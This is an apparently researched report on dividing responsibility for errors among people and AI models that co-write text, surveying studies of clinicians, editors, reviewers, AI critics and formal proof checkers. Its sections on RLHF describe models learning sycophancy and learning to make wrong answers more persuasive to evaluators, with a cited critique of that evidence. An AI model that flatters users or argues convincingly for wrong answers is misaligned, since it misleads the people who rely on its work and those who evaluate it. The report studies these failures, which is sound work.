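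In 638 real conversations, the models did only 11–26% of the goal-shaping. They supplied a larger share of the detailed requirements, including 47% of those in data analysis. In simulated conversations, the assistant's share of requirements rose from 31% to 70% when the simulated user gave only vague directions. One such user suggested that two topics might be relevant to a literature review. The assistant then decided, among other things, that the review must be one continuous narrative without subheadings.

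People don't always notice these decisions. Ten participants planned trips with a model and then looked at CoTrace's analysis of their conversations. Nine said it showed them something they had missed, and on average participants lowered their rating of their own part in carrying out the work by 1.8 points on a five-point scale. The study was small, and seeing the scores may have swayed the participants. Kim, Mindel and colleagues also warn that the scores do not measure responsibility. In another small test, two evaluators used CoTrace to inspect the same student's conversations with a model. One gave the work 0 and the other left the mark at 100.

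In the test-set example, the premise that the two sets are comparable could easily have come from the model. Suppose the researcher first uploads the files and asks for a quick comparison. The model proposes treating the sets as comparable, and the researcher agrees without checking. A week later, the researcher starts a new session and writes that the sets are comparable. An investigator who sees only the final prompt would trace the premise to the researcher. A model may also become less likely to object as a conversation goes on. *FPCO-Dialog* (2026), a test of models that handle images and text, reports that some corrected false premises noticeably less often after the first one.

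### Does the prompt writer own the premises?

It seems natural to hold whoever writes a prompt responsible for its premises. Most real questions rest on true assumptions, as *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) points out, and checking those assumptions badly makes ordinary answers worse. A drafting model that disputed every sentence would be useless. If the researcher had written that both sets came from the same supplier, and nothing in the files suggested otherwise, the model could reasonably have accepted the claim.

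Owning the premise makes the researcher accountable for explaining and correcting the statement about the test sets, even if the model suggested it a week earlier, because the researcher vouched for it by repeating it. This does not excuse the drafting model, which had two files that contradicted the statement. The model also added the conclusion that the training change caused the fall, which was not in the prompt, though it would have been a natural conclusion if the sets had been comparable.

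### Does a model that silently fills a gap share the fault?

Every draft fills gaps that the prompt leaves open, and models often fill them correctly, so leaving an assumption unmentioned isn't a fault in itself. It is easier to defend a narrower rule that the model should mention an assumption if another reasonable one would change the conclusion. Under this rule, the model should mention an assumption about whether the test sets are comparable, but needn't mention one about the number of decimal places. The rule would also be easy to follow in the many RPCBench cases where the model had already identified the gap while reasoning and needed only to add a sentence to the answer.

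By this standard, the caveat in the test-set example counts in the drafting model's favour, although the draft's conclusion ignored it. If the prompt had not mentioned comparability and the draft had contained no caveat, the model would have made the assumption by itself and hidden it from the editor. The model would then be more at fault and the editor less so, although the editor would still have had the files.

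## What do people correct, miss and break when they edit AI drafts?

An editor can repair a flawed draft before anyone relies on it, whoever is at fault for the flaws. Most of the evidence on how well editors do this comes from medicine, where clinicians already edit and sign AI drafts of messages and notes. Medical texts suit such research because investigators can compare the signed version with a recording or the patient's chart.

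### Errors that physicians sent on

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro and colleagues, 2025), 20 primary care physicians each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies to edit and send. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. According to PcMED Project's summary of the study, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 physicians missed the error in each of these drafts. On average, physicians missed the errors in two thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one physician addressed all four. In a survey, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

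The medical reference service epocrates reports that physicians sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited, and that 13 to 15 physicians dealt inadequately with the errors. The percentages probably give the range across the four drafts, since 35% and 45% of 20 physicians are exactly 7 and 9. If so, at least four physicians per draft edited the reply but failed to fix the error.

Every physician worked from drafts, so the simulation can't show whether they would have made fewer mistakes by writing the replies themselves. It may also overstate how many errors reach patients, because clinicians in real clinics can avoid a bad draft's errors by discarding it. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* reports audit logs from 75 health professionals in New York, who used only 19.4% of such drafts overall. The system also drafted replies to many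 messages that nobody answered, so the professionals didn't necessarily reject the rest as faulty.

### Why counting edits does not measure checking

A trial in a paediatric emergency department shows that editors can change a lot in an AI draft and still leave errors in place. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) gives the main results of the trial, which appeared as a preprint in October 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge documents either assembled from standard templates or drafted by a language model. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts.

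Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts (83%). They removed 18 of the 22 statements that the model had added without support, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that it had expanded wrongly, so 20 of these 44 errors were still there when they signed. A hospital that tracked only how many drafts its clinicians edited might therefore overestimate how well they checked them.

A likely reason for the difference is that an unsupported statement adds an event that never happened, which a clinician who has just seen the child may notice. A wrongly expanded abbreviation replaces the correct words. "MS", for example, can mean mitral stenosis or multiple sclerosis, and either looks natural in a list of diagnoses. To catch the mistake, the clinician has to remember the original shorthand or check it.

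The clinicians may also have focused on what mattered most. The researchers found no seriously consequential discrepancies in the 117 final records, and families understood the two kinds of document about equally well. These results are reassuring about this department, but they don't make the number of edits a better measure of how carefully clinicians checked the drafts.

An edit count adds together corrections, changes of style and new mistakes. What matters to a reader is a different sum:

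errors in the signed text = errors in the draft − errors corrected + errors introduced

Edit distance, which measures how many insertions, deletions and replacements turn one text into another, can mislead as a measure of how carefully someone checked a draft. An editor who rewrites forty words to shorten a note but misses a wrong dose would look far more thorough than one who corrects a single digit in the dose and signs. A careful editor who receives a sound draft would also have a low count, because there is nothing to correct.

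*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* lists edit distance and message length as common measures in studies of AI-drafted replies, and reports that clinicians in live pilots needed to edit nearly all the drafts they used. Much of that editing may have little to do with errors. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* describes a Dartmouth study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their physicians, in which AI replies were frequently too long and skipped follow-up questions. The replies also contained inaccurate details, but a physician can cut a reply by half without checking any of them.

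How much people edit also depends on who they think wrote the text. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to prepare abstracts for an imaginary conference, with pay that rewarded good work. Some received an abstract written by a person and others one written by AI, and only some were told which. Those who didn't know the source edited the AI abstracts less than the human ones, often because they found them more readable. Those who knew the source edited both kinds about equally. Hazra and colleagues conclude that beliefs about AI authorship, more than the quality of the text, drove much of the editing.

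A better method is to list the errors in the draft, check which ones remain in the signed version, and then search that version for new errors. This requires a saved draft and someone who knows the right answers, which is probably why edit counts are more common.

### When editing improves a text and when it makes it worse

The largest improvement comes from an older technology, speech recognition. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 notes that doctors dictated in 2016. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. Zhou and colleagues called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how somebody interpreted the note and so affect the patient's future care.

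| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors in all notes |
|---|---|---|
| Software output | 138 of 217 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 of 217 (14.7%) | 41 |
| Signed by the doctor | 17 of 217 (7.8%) | 21 |

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of software that writes notes from consultations, cites the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% as evidence that human review makes a meaningful difference. It does, but transcriptionists account for most of it, since 427 of the 447 errors removed were gone before the doctor saw the text. Transcriptionists are trained to correct text and could listen to the recording. The doctors probably relied on memory, and half of the notes waited more than 23 hours for a signature. The doctors still halved the number of remaining errors, which were presumably the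 harder ones.

Some of those errors were easy to see. Transcriptionists mark words they can't make out with a row of question marks for the doctor to fill in, and 16 signed notes still had these marks in them. In three cases the missing word was clinically significant. Everyone missed another error because it left no gap. A doctor dictated that a patient should take the painkiller oxycodone every four hours as needed. The software left out "as needed", and two people failed to put it back before the note was signed. This is a dropped qualification, like the deleted caveat in the test-set example, except that here the software dropped it.

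Editing adds less when the drafts are better. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on discharge notes from their own hospital in Seoul. Six emergency physicians wrote notes for 50 cases by hand and later edited the model's drafts for the same cases. Three other physicians then rated all the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing how each had been produced.

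| Average rating | Written by hand | Raw AI draft | Edited AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical utility | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

Editing made the notes more concise but lowered their scores for completeness and correctness. The physicians may have cut details that the raters wanted to keep. However, the raters saw each raw draft six times, once beside each physician's version, and may have come to recognise it. When Song and colleagues used only the first rating of each case, edited and raw drafts differed significantly only in conciseness. That analysis had far fewer ratings, so it could have missed a small difference. The raters also agreed least about correctness. The study is therefore weak evidence that editing did harm, though it gives no sign that editing made these notes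 more correct on average.

Five of the six physicians made an important correction that the average doesn't show. They removed the only invention Song and colleagues found in the 50 drafts, a record of a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. The least experienced physician left it in. The drafts also contained six omissions. Of the 36 corresponding handwritten notes, 21 lacked the same item, which suggests that many physicians didn't think it worth recording. Song and colleagues don't report how often the editors restored the missing items.

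Omissions are especially hard for editors to catch because, as O'Kane and colleagues point out, editors have to notice what is absent. In the research they review, omissions were more common than inventions, affecting 3.45% of transcript sentences, while 1.47% of note sentences were invented. However, 44% of inventions were classed as major, compared with 16.7% of omissions. O'Kane and colleagues also worry that a fluent draft gets less scrutiny than a rough one, though *Augmentation or erosion*, another review, found no direct test of whether fluent AI text increases automation bias.

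A trial in Kyoto had the opposite result from the Korean study. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned eye doctors to write documents for six invented patients from scratch or to edit AI drafts. On a scale from 0 to 10, editing raised the scores of discharge summaries from 6.0 to 7.8 and referral letters from 5.3 to 8.0. The edited drafts also scored higher than documents written from scratch, which averaged 6.9 and 6.8 respectively. Only 17 doctors completed the trial, and a single specialist rated all the documents for each patient, so nobody could check whether another specialist would have agreed.

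Draft quality may explain much of the difference. Song and colleagues' model was trained on the hospital's own notes, while the Kyoto doctors received text that a small general-purpose model had fitted into templates. Editors have more to repair in a weak draft, but they can damage a good one just as easily.

An editor who reduces the number of errors in weak drafts can increase it in better ones. Suppose an editor corrects half the errors in a draft and introduces one new error in every ten texts. If each draft contains one error, ten texts have ten errors before editing and six afterwards. If only one draft in ten contains an error, ten texts have one error before editing and an average of one and a half afterwards. This count treats all errors as equal, but removing mention of a treatment that never took place may be worth losing several small details. Still, an editor who was useful with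 an older model may need to change less and check more with a better one.

This calculation would be much more useful with real rates of introduced errors. But Song and colleagues report average ratings, and Zhou and colleagues report the total number of errors at each stage, so in both studies a new error can cancel out a correction.

### What clinicians change in AI-drafted visit notes

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation*, took 200 notes that AI had drafted from conversations with patients in everyday practice and compared them with the versions that 73 clinicians finalised. They sorted 713 edited passages by what had changed, and one passage could fall into several groups.

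Most edits concerned medical content. Tests, procedures and other orders came up in 40.0% of the passages, symptoms in 30.3%, medication in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. One clinician changed "Keppra one pump BID", a meaningless dose of an epilepsy drug, to the usable "Keppra 500 mg BID". Clinicians also turned long paragraphs into lists, moved details to other sections and replaced everyday phrases with medical terms.

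Clinicians changed how certain a statement sounded in only 4.1% of the passages, often making it more cautious, for instance by changing "due to" to "likely due to". Of the edits in the study, these come closest to correcting reasoning, because they change how strongly the note links a cause to an effect. Guo and colleagues suggest that overconfident notes may create legal as well as clinical risks, which gives clinicians a reason to add cautious wording that people writing research reports may not have.

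Some other edits could remove useful information. Clinicians cut or rewrote phrases such as "which she believes are related to her thyroid condition". That makes a note shorter and more factual, but the patient's explanation may matter to the next doctor. Guo and colleagues did not check whether the drafts or the edits were correct, so an edit to a dose could be a correction, an update or a new mistake. They also included only notes that clinicians had edited. Their results show what clinicians pay attention to when they edit, but not how many errors they miss.

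### When a newsroom counts every error as the AI's

*The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (Wang, Lua and colleagues, 2025) followed five student journalists for 14 weeks as they turned news articles into short videos. The students could use a tool built on the language model GPT-4 to draft a script. They typically rewrote about half of the draft, performed the script on camera and showed the video to a faculty member, who decided whether to publish it.

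The faculty member found 15 major problems, which meant reshooting the whole video, and 19 minor ones, which meant reshooting part of it. The faculty member attributed 11 of the major and 15 of the minor problems to the AI. Most concerned tone, length or clarity. Several videos sounded like advertisements, and one news report script included the phrase "a little bird told me." The students had spoken these lines aloud, so they can't have overlooked them. They typically answered "I guess it seemed OK" when asked why they had kept them.

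The figures depend on a rule for assigning errors. If a script drafted by the AI and edited by a student contained incorrect information, the error counted as the AI's. Wang and colleagues reason that a person should have caught the error but might not have needed to if the AI had not introduced it. This is a sensible way to count for someone who wants to improve the tool, but one could equally say that the error would have done no harm if the student had removed it.

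The rule also assumes that the student would have avoided the problem without the tool. One student made three videos without it, and all three scripts had too little information to be published. The AI was blamed for 26 of the 34 problems (76%), and the students used the tool for 20 of the 26 videos (77%). The AI's share of the problems is about what one would expect if scripts drafted with the tool had no more problems than the others.

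Taken literally, the rule would attribute even errors that a student introduced while editing to the AI. In the test-set example, deleting the caveat would count as the drafting model's error, even though the model had written the caveat, and the researcher's false statement in the prompt would not count. The faculty member may have made exceptions in such cases, having discussed the videos with the students before attributing problems.

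Recording who introduced each problem and who missed it would be more informative. Most of the 26 problems would then count as introduced by the AI and missed by a student. The faculty member would get credit for catching all of them, but only because the study counted the problems the faculty member noticed and left out any that both people missed.

### From notes and news to long chains of reasoning

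These studies measured wrong facts, missing details, poor style and the amount of editing. None measured how often an editor notices that a conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence. The abstracts in Hazra and colleagues' experiment are the closest to a research analysis, but reviewers voted on whether to accept each abstract, which doesn't test whether its claims were sound.

The percentages are unlikely to carry over to research reports. The physicians in Seoul took a median of 32 seconds to edit a note, while the editor of a report may have days and can repeat a calculation. But a clinician has usually met the patient, and the editor of an analysis may never have seen the data.

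The kinds of error editors miss seem more likely to be similar. Clinicians were good at removing things that didn't belong but poor at noticing a plausible phrase in the wrong place. An unsupported inference usually looks like a plausible phrase in the wrong place. Readers expect a report on a training change to say whether the change worked, so an unsupported claim that it caused the fall in false answers doesn't stand out.

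Errors in reasoning are also harder to repair. A clinician who corrects an abbreviation has usually removed the error, but an editor who corrects a premise also has to find every later step that depends on it. In the test-set example, the editor could correct the report to say that the second set was easier but forget to change the conclusion. The conclusion would then contradict the corrected premise, yet a count of corrected statements would show an improvement.

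Small error rates also add up over many steps. If an argument needs ten steps and each has a 3% chance of still being wrong after editing, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 26%, assuming the errors are independent. One wrong step is enough to make the argument fail, whereas a discharge note with one wrong detail may still be useful for everything else.

The transcriptionists had the recording to compare with the text, and their results suggest that someone editing an analysis could address this problem by checking the draft against the data. In the test-set example, an editor who improved the wording without opening the files would have had no more evidence to check it against than the doctors who signed their notes from memory.

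## How well do reviewers catch subtle errors, and what helps them?

In controlled studies, reviewers miss many of an AI's errors even though they only have to judge whether a draft is right, not rewrite it as an editor would. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

### Clinicians and students judging AI advice

*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) reports on a study, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026, in which junior clinicians looked for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) in medical information from GPT-4o. The clinicians detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians detected none. They did no better when the clinical stakes were higher, so it may be unwise to assume that reviewers will be more careful when it matters most. The encounters were simulated,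 and experienced physicians might do better.

A randomised trial in *NEJM AI* measured how much bad advice from a model harms diagnosis when physicians have AI training and are free to ignore the model (preprint: *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions with clinically significant errors that the researchers had inserted. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. The main outcome was a composite score for diagnostic reasoning.

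Ashoo reports that physicians offered error-free ChatGPT advice were 90% accurate and those offered flawed advice were 76% accurate, a gap of 14 percentage points. If the errors had no effect on physicians who didn't consult ChatGPT, the gap among those who did was about 20 points. But both groups were offered AI advice, so the gap may include a benefit from good advice as well as harm from bad advice.

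The trial can't show whether the AI training affected automation bias, because every participant had taken the course. Ashoo also writes that the training made no difference, but untrained physicians might have lost more than 14 points, or the same amount. The result does show that 20 hours of training was not enough to protect physicians from a model's mistakes.

In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomised 111 novice medical students and had some make diagnoses without any AI explanation, a comparison the physicians' trial lacked. Misleading explanations made the students significantly less accurate than this group, while correct explanations gave no significant improvement. A trial of this size could have missed a modest benefit, and beginners may not know enough to use a good explanation. The students also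 weren't reliably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, so reviewers who double-check only the passages they doubt may miss errors in the passages they feel sure about.

### Proofs that look right

A diagnosis tests medical knowledge as well as reasoning. A mathematical proof is a purer test of reasoning, because it is supposed to give the reader every step. In *Gödel Test*, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) gave GPT-5 five conjectures from their own field, a branch of optimisation, with one or two relevant papers for each. The model solved three almost correctly. Its other two proofs looked plausible and even convincing to them at first, and they found deep flaws only when they checked the details. Checking took so long that they limited the study to five problems and one model.

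Even a mostly correct proof contained a hidden assumption. For any v ≥ 0, GPT-5 used the inequality

⟨v, ∇f(y)⟩ ≥ f(y + v) − f(y)

where f is a function defined on points whose coordinates lie between 0 and 1. The inequality holds only if v ≤ 1 − y, since otherwise y + v falls outside that range. GPT-5 neither stated this condition nor checked it. In this proof, v was 1 − y multiplied, coordinate by coordinate, by numbers no greater than 1, so the condition happened to hold. A reader who accepted the inequality as written would have reached the right verdict by luck.

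### How many planted errors human reviewers find

People miss errors in reasoning even when no AI is involved. For *Who reviews the reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues sent a medical journal's reviewers an invented manuscript containing ten major errors. The 203 who reviewed it found about a third of these errors on average, and 68% did not realise that the results didn't support the conclusions. The signed report in the test-set example also draws a conclusion that its results don't support.

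Ten years later, Schroter, Black and colleagues ran a larger experiment, described in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008). They gave 607 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* three papers with nine major errors each. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 errors per paper, and short training courses made little difference.

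In a similar test reported in *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker found 60.0% of 90 errors planted in AI papers, including 66.7% of those in formulas but only 55.9% of those in the text. The planted errors were different from those given to human reviewers, so the result doesn't show that the checker is better than people. An altered formula may contradict the line below it, but noticing a badly designed trial requires knowing how trials work.

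The checker also flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 real papers, and people confirmed 263 of them (83.2%). They judged only 86 of the confirmed mistakes to be substantive, so an author using the checker would spend much of their time on trivial corrections.

### How training can make wrong answers more persuasive

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people don't notice that an answer is wrong, it can receive as much reward as a right one.

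*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how this process can strengthen a model's tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs. One method it considers generates N answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers makes a small flaw in the reward model much more harmful. Suppose one answer in ten is wrong but so well argued that the reward model scores it above any sound answer. A single answer has a 10% chance of being one of these, while the highest-scoring of 16 answers has a chance of 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%.

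*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training has this effect on real people. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong output as correct.

| Task and source of reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
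| Questions, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training barely changed how often the output was correct. On the questions, the trained model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read, yet they often passed the few simple tests that evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness doesn't explain the results for programs.

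The training was unusual, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the software had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model was given none of the passage. The language model could therefore learn to sound right, with little chance of learning to be right. When they supplied the full passages and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. They corrected only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the experiment with human evaluators.

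In their reply, published in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, Wen and colleagues argue that the set-up is realistic because many companies can't afford to train on long texts and human supervisors don't have time to read long sources. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that training on human approval can reward misleading answers, but doubt that the experiment shows how often ordinary training does so.

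The critique largely doesn't affect the finding about people. The evaluators accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers even though they had the passage in front of them. Together, the experiments suggest that it matters a great deal whether a model's answers can be checked by whoever rewards it. If the people giving feedback on reports like the one in the test-set example never open the data, a model trained on that feedback may learn to write convincing causal explanations.

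### Making reviewers stop and check

One remedy is to have people answer the question before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with other ways of making people think before they accept a suggestion. In their experiment with 199 participants, these designs reduced over-reliance more than explaining the AI's suggestion did. But participants rated the most effective designs lowest, so reviewers may avoid them. In the test-set example, an editor could look at both files and write down what they support before opening the draft. That takes time, but much less than writing the whole report.

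Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a lighter intervention on 72 physicians with AI training. Three of the six cases came with seriously flawed advice from ChatGPT. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark score and, for each case, an accuracy rating averaged from three other models' ratings and shown with a traffic light. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

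The interval is wide, and the trial can't show which cue helped because the physicians saw both together. Half of the cases contained flawed advice, probably far more than a physician would see in practice. If errors are rare, reviewers will see mostly green lights and may come to rely on them as they relied on the advice.

Checking each claim against its source is another common recommendation. In Ashoo's version, the physician checks that the source exists and contains the claim, then that the model has interpreted the source properly, and finally that the conclusion follows from all the evidence together. The last step can take nearly as much work as reaching the conclusion from scratch.

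It is also the step that would expose the error in the test-set example. Ashoo notes that there is little direct evidence on how well physicians catch errors in a synthesis whose citations are all accurate.

### AI critics

Before reading a text, a reviewer can also run it through an AI critic, a model whose task is to find errors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes OSVerify, a critic that Liu helped develop. One agent divides a proof into parts and lists possible errors. Another examines each possible error separately and classifies it as unreal, minor or substantial. The design relies on errors being easier to confirm than to find.

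OSVerify's developers measure the share of invalid proofs a method rejects while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones, because a critic that rejected every proof would catch every error but be useless. The table gives results for an open model that they chose because it is weak relative to the difficulty of the problems.

| Method | Undergraduate competition problems | Hard2Verify | Recent research lemmas |
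|---|---|---|---|
| One AI judge | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote of 16 AI judgements | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with extra training | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

The zeros mean that a single judge could stay within the limit on false alarms only by accepting every proof. OSVerify did much better than voting on all three sets. The exact percentages are less certain, because the limit allows only one or two false alarms in each set of 35 to 50 valid proofs.

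Critics can also find errors that stronger models miss. Liu and two colleagues used AI to prove the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 55 years. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra checked an early draft over twelve rounds and found nothing wrong. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found an error that affected three places and suggested repairs. The case shows that a dozen rounds of AI review can miss an error, but it doesn't show how often OSVerify helps, because Liu selected it as a success. A run of OSVerify usually takes one to five hours.

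Disagreement between repeated checks can also be informative. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026), a model judged each proof eight times, and human annotators then checked a sample of 600.

| Judgements that found no error | Proofs with a substantive error, according to people |
|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 7.5% |
| 7 of 8 | 30.2% |
| 1 to 6 of 8 | 76.4% |

A proof was four times as likely to contain a real error if it had drawn a single objection. Still, people accepted 68.4% of the proofs with exactly one objection, so it is better to respond to an objection by rechecking the proof than by rejecting it.

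A critic can raise a false alarm when a correct answer doesn't match its idea of a good one. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge flagged 29 errors in proofs, and experts confirmed 26. The other three proofs were correct, but the judge had compared them with a more extensive human proof and flagged them for omitting a case that the statement did not require.

### Errors that people and models notice differently

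*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, which uses language models to look for mistakes in tests of AI agents. Each test has written instructions, a reference solution and a program that scores the agent's answer. Reasonable instructions can still be inconsistent with a solution that runs correctly. Finding such inconsistencies is similar to comparing the researcher's prompt with the two files in the test-set example.

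In one biology task, the reference solution dropped two samples, but the instructions did not mention this. All five models that Tu and colleagues tried flagged the omission, which expert reviewers had missed. Tu and colleagues suggest that whoever wrote the solution had a good reason to drop the samples, and that experts find it hard to notice when a familiar assumption is left unstated. In another task, the experts required the answer as a decimal proportion instead of a percentage. The models had not suggested this change, which was unnecessary because the scoring system already accepted both.

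Experts had corrected 24 issues in a set of 50 tasks. The five models together identified 20 exactly, while the best single model identified 13. The audit cost less than $15 and took under 12 minutes, but it produced 383 findings. Tu and colleagues needed just under an hour to sort through the 272 that did not match the experts' corrections. The sorting was worth the time because it turned up 24 strong candidates, which came down to five distinct likely flaws that the experts had missed.

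*Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (Wu, 2026) compared AI reviews with the human reviews of 20 computer architecture papers, all from Wu's own submission history. Ten AI reviewers, using Claude Opus 4.7, raised 85% of the human reviewers' concerns. They also wrote an average of 94 comments per paper, 29 of which matched no human concern. Four AI reviewers raised 72% of the human reviewers' concerns, with an average of 9 unmatched comments per paper.

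Wu's software reduces the reading by merging similar comments and ranking the resulting groups. The top ten groups covered 56% of the human concerns that the AI had caught. Wu estimates that conference reviewers spend about a day on each paper, so an author could reasonably read those ten groups before submitting.

Wu's 85% is probably too high because it includes partial matches, and an AI model decided what counted as a match. The number of false alarms may also be too high, because Wu counts any comment that no human reviewer made as a false alarm. The models' correct objection to the two dropped samples would count as a false alarm by that standard. Human reviewers miss most planted errors, so agreement with them is a poor test of whether a comment is right.

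### False alarms when errors are rare

*The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) describes hypothetical AI systems that write mathematical papers, of which only one in a hundred contains an error. A mathematician could spend every day confirming that papers are correct and still miss the flawed one. A critic that flags possible errors would reduce the work of checking, but as errors became rarer, a larger share of its warnings would be false.

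Suppose a critic rejects 58% of invalid proofs and 5% of valid ones, like OSVerify on the research lemmas.

| Invalid proofs in 1,000 | Correct rejections | False alarms | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58 | 45 | 42 |
| 10 | about 6 | about 50 | about 4 |

More than half of the critic's rejections are correct when one proof in ten is invalid, but only about one in ten is correct when one proof in a hundred is invalid. In the second case, a reviewer who reads only the rejected proofs reads about 55 instead of 1,000. But the reviewer may get used to false alarms and dismiss a real error, and will never see the four errors that the critic missed.

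### What a formal proof checker leaves to the reviewer

A formal proof checker avoids this problem for proofs written in its own language. In Lean, the best-known example, a small trusted program called the kernel mechanically checks every step. Alpöge announced a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 after working with Claude. According to Liu, the proof has about 17 million lines. Nobody could review a proof that long by reading it, but the kernel can check it.

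People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Liu describes a dispute over OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion with an added force. The proof came with about 230,000 lines of Lean, and critics questioned whether the Lean theorem accurately stated the original problem.

In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examined 18 assessments of ten earlier OpenAI results, all with Lean proofs. They found no confirmed substantive error that remained unresolved in any main result, though some assessments were more thorough than others. They recommend that mathematicians also reconstruct such proofs and use the results in their own work.

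Lean is less useful for most co-written analyses, which depend on data. It can't determine whether two test sets are equally difficult. But anyone who tried to prove in Lean that the training change caused the fall in false answers would have to state the assumption that the sets were comparable. A reviewer would then see the premise missing from the signed report and could ask for evidence of it.

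## How can responsibility be divided when several contributors could have prevented the error?

In the test-set example, the researcher, the drafting model and the editor could each have prevented the error. Identifying a decisive error shows one repair that would have worked, but not how responsible each contributor was. Researchers have proposed several formulas for measuring responsibility, and the same editor can score anywhere from 0 to 1 depending on the formula.

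### Counting the changes that would have mattered

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define the degree of responsibility of someone whose action was a cause of an outcome as

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that action made the difference. An action that was not a cause has degree 0. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, any of the six supporters could have reversed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has degree 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one more vote mattered, so each voter has degree 1/6.

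Suppose the test-set example ends with a signed report that credits the training change with the fall in false answers and gives readers no warning. A correct prompt, a more careful model or a retained caveat would have prevented this on its own. The researcher, the model and the editor therefore each have degree 1, for a total of 3. *Responsibility and the 'Pie Fallacy'* (2021) argues that responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided into shares, because how responsible one person is doesn't depend on how responsible anyone else is. The editor, for example, could have kept the caveat however careless the researcher had been.

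The degrees of responsibility fall when there is more than one sufficient cause. Suppose the researcher chose an easier second test set and a colleague also scored that set more leniently, and either flaw was enough to make the comparison invalid. Correcting one flaw would leave the comparison invalid unless somebody also corrected the other, so k is 1 and each person has degree 1/2. The researcher's degree has halved because a colleague also made a mistake. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that American tort law often does not reduce responsibility in this way.

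The formula also does not account for the size of each contribution. Chockler and Halpern suggest adding weights. In their example, a porch that can bear 999 pounds collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. Before weighting, they give each person a degree of responsibility of 1/2. By their own definition, both should have degree 1, because removing either load would have saved the porch, and weights would not change that. Weights do work if the porch can bear only 50 pounds, because either load is then enough to break it. The weighted degrees are then 0.9 for the larger load and 0.1 for the smaller.

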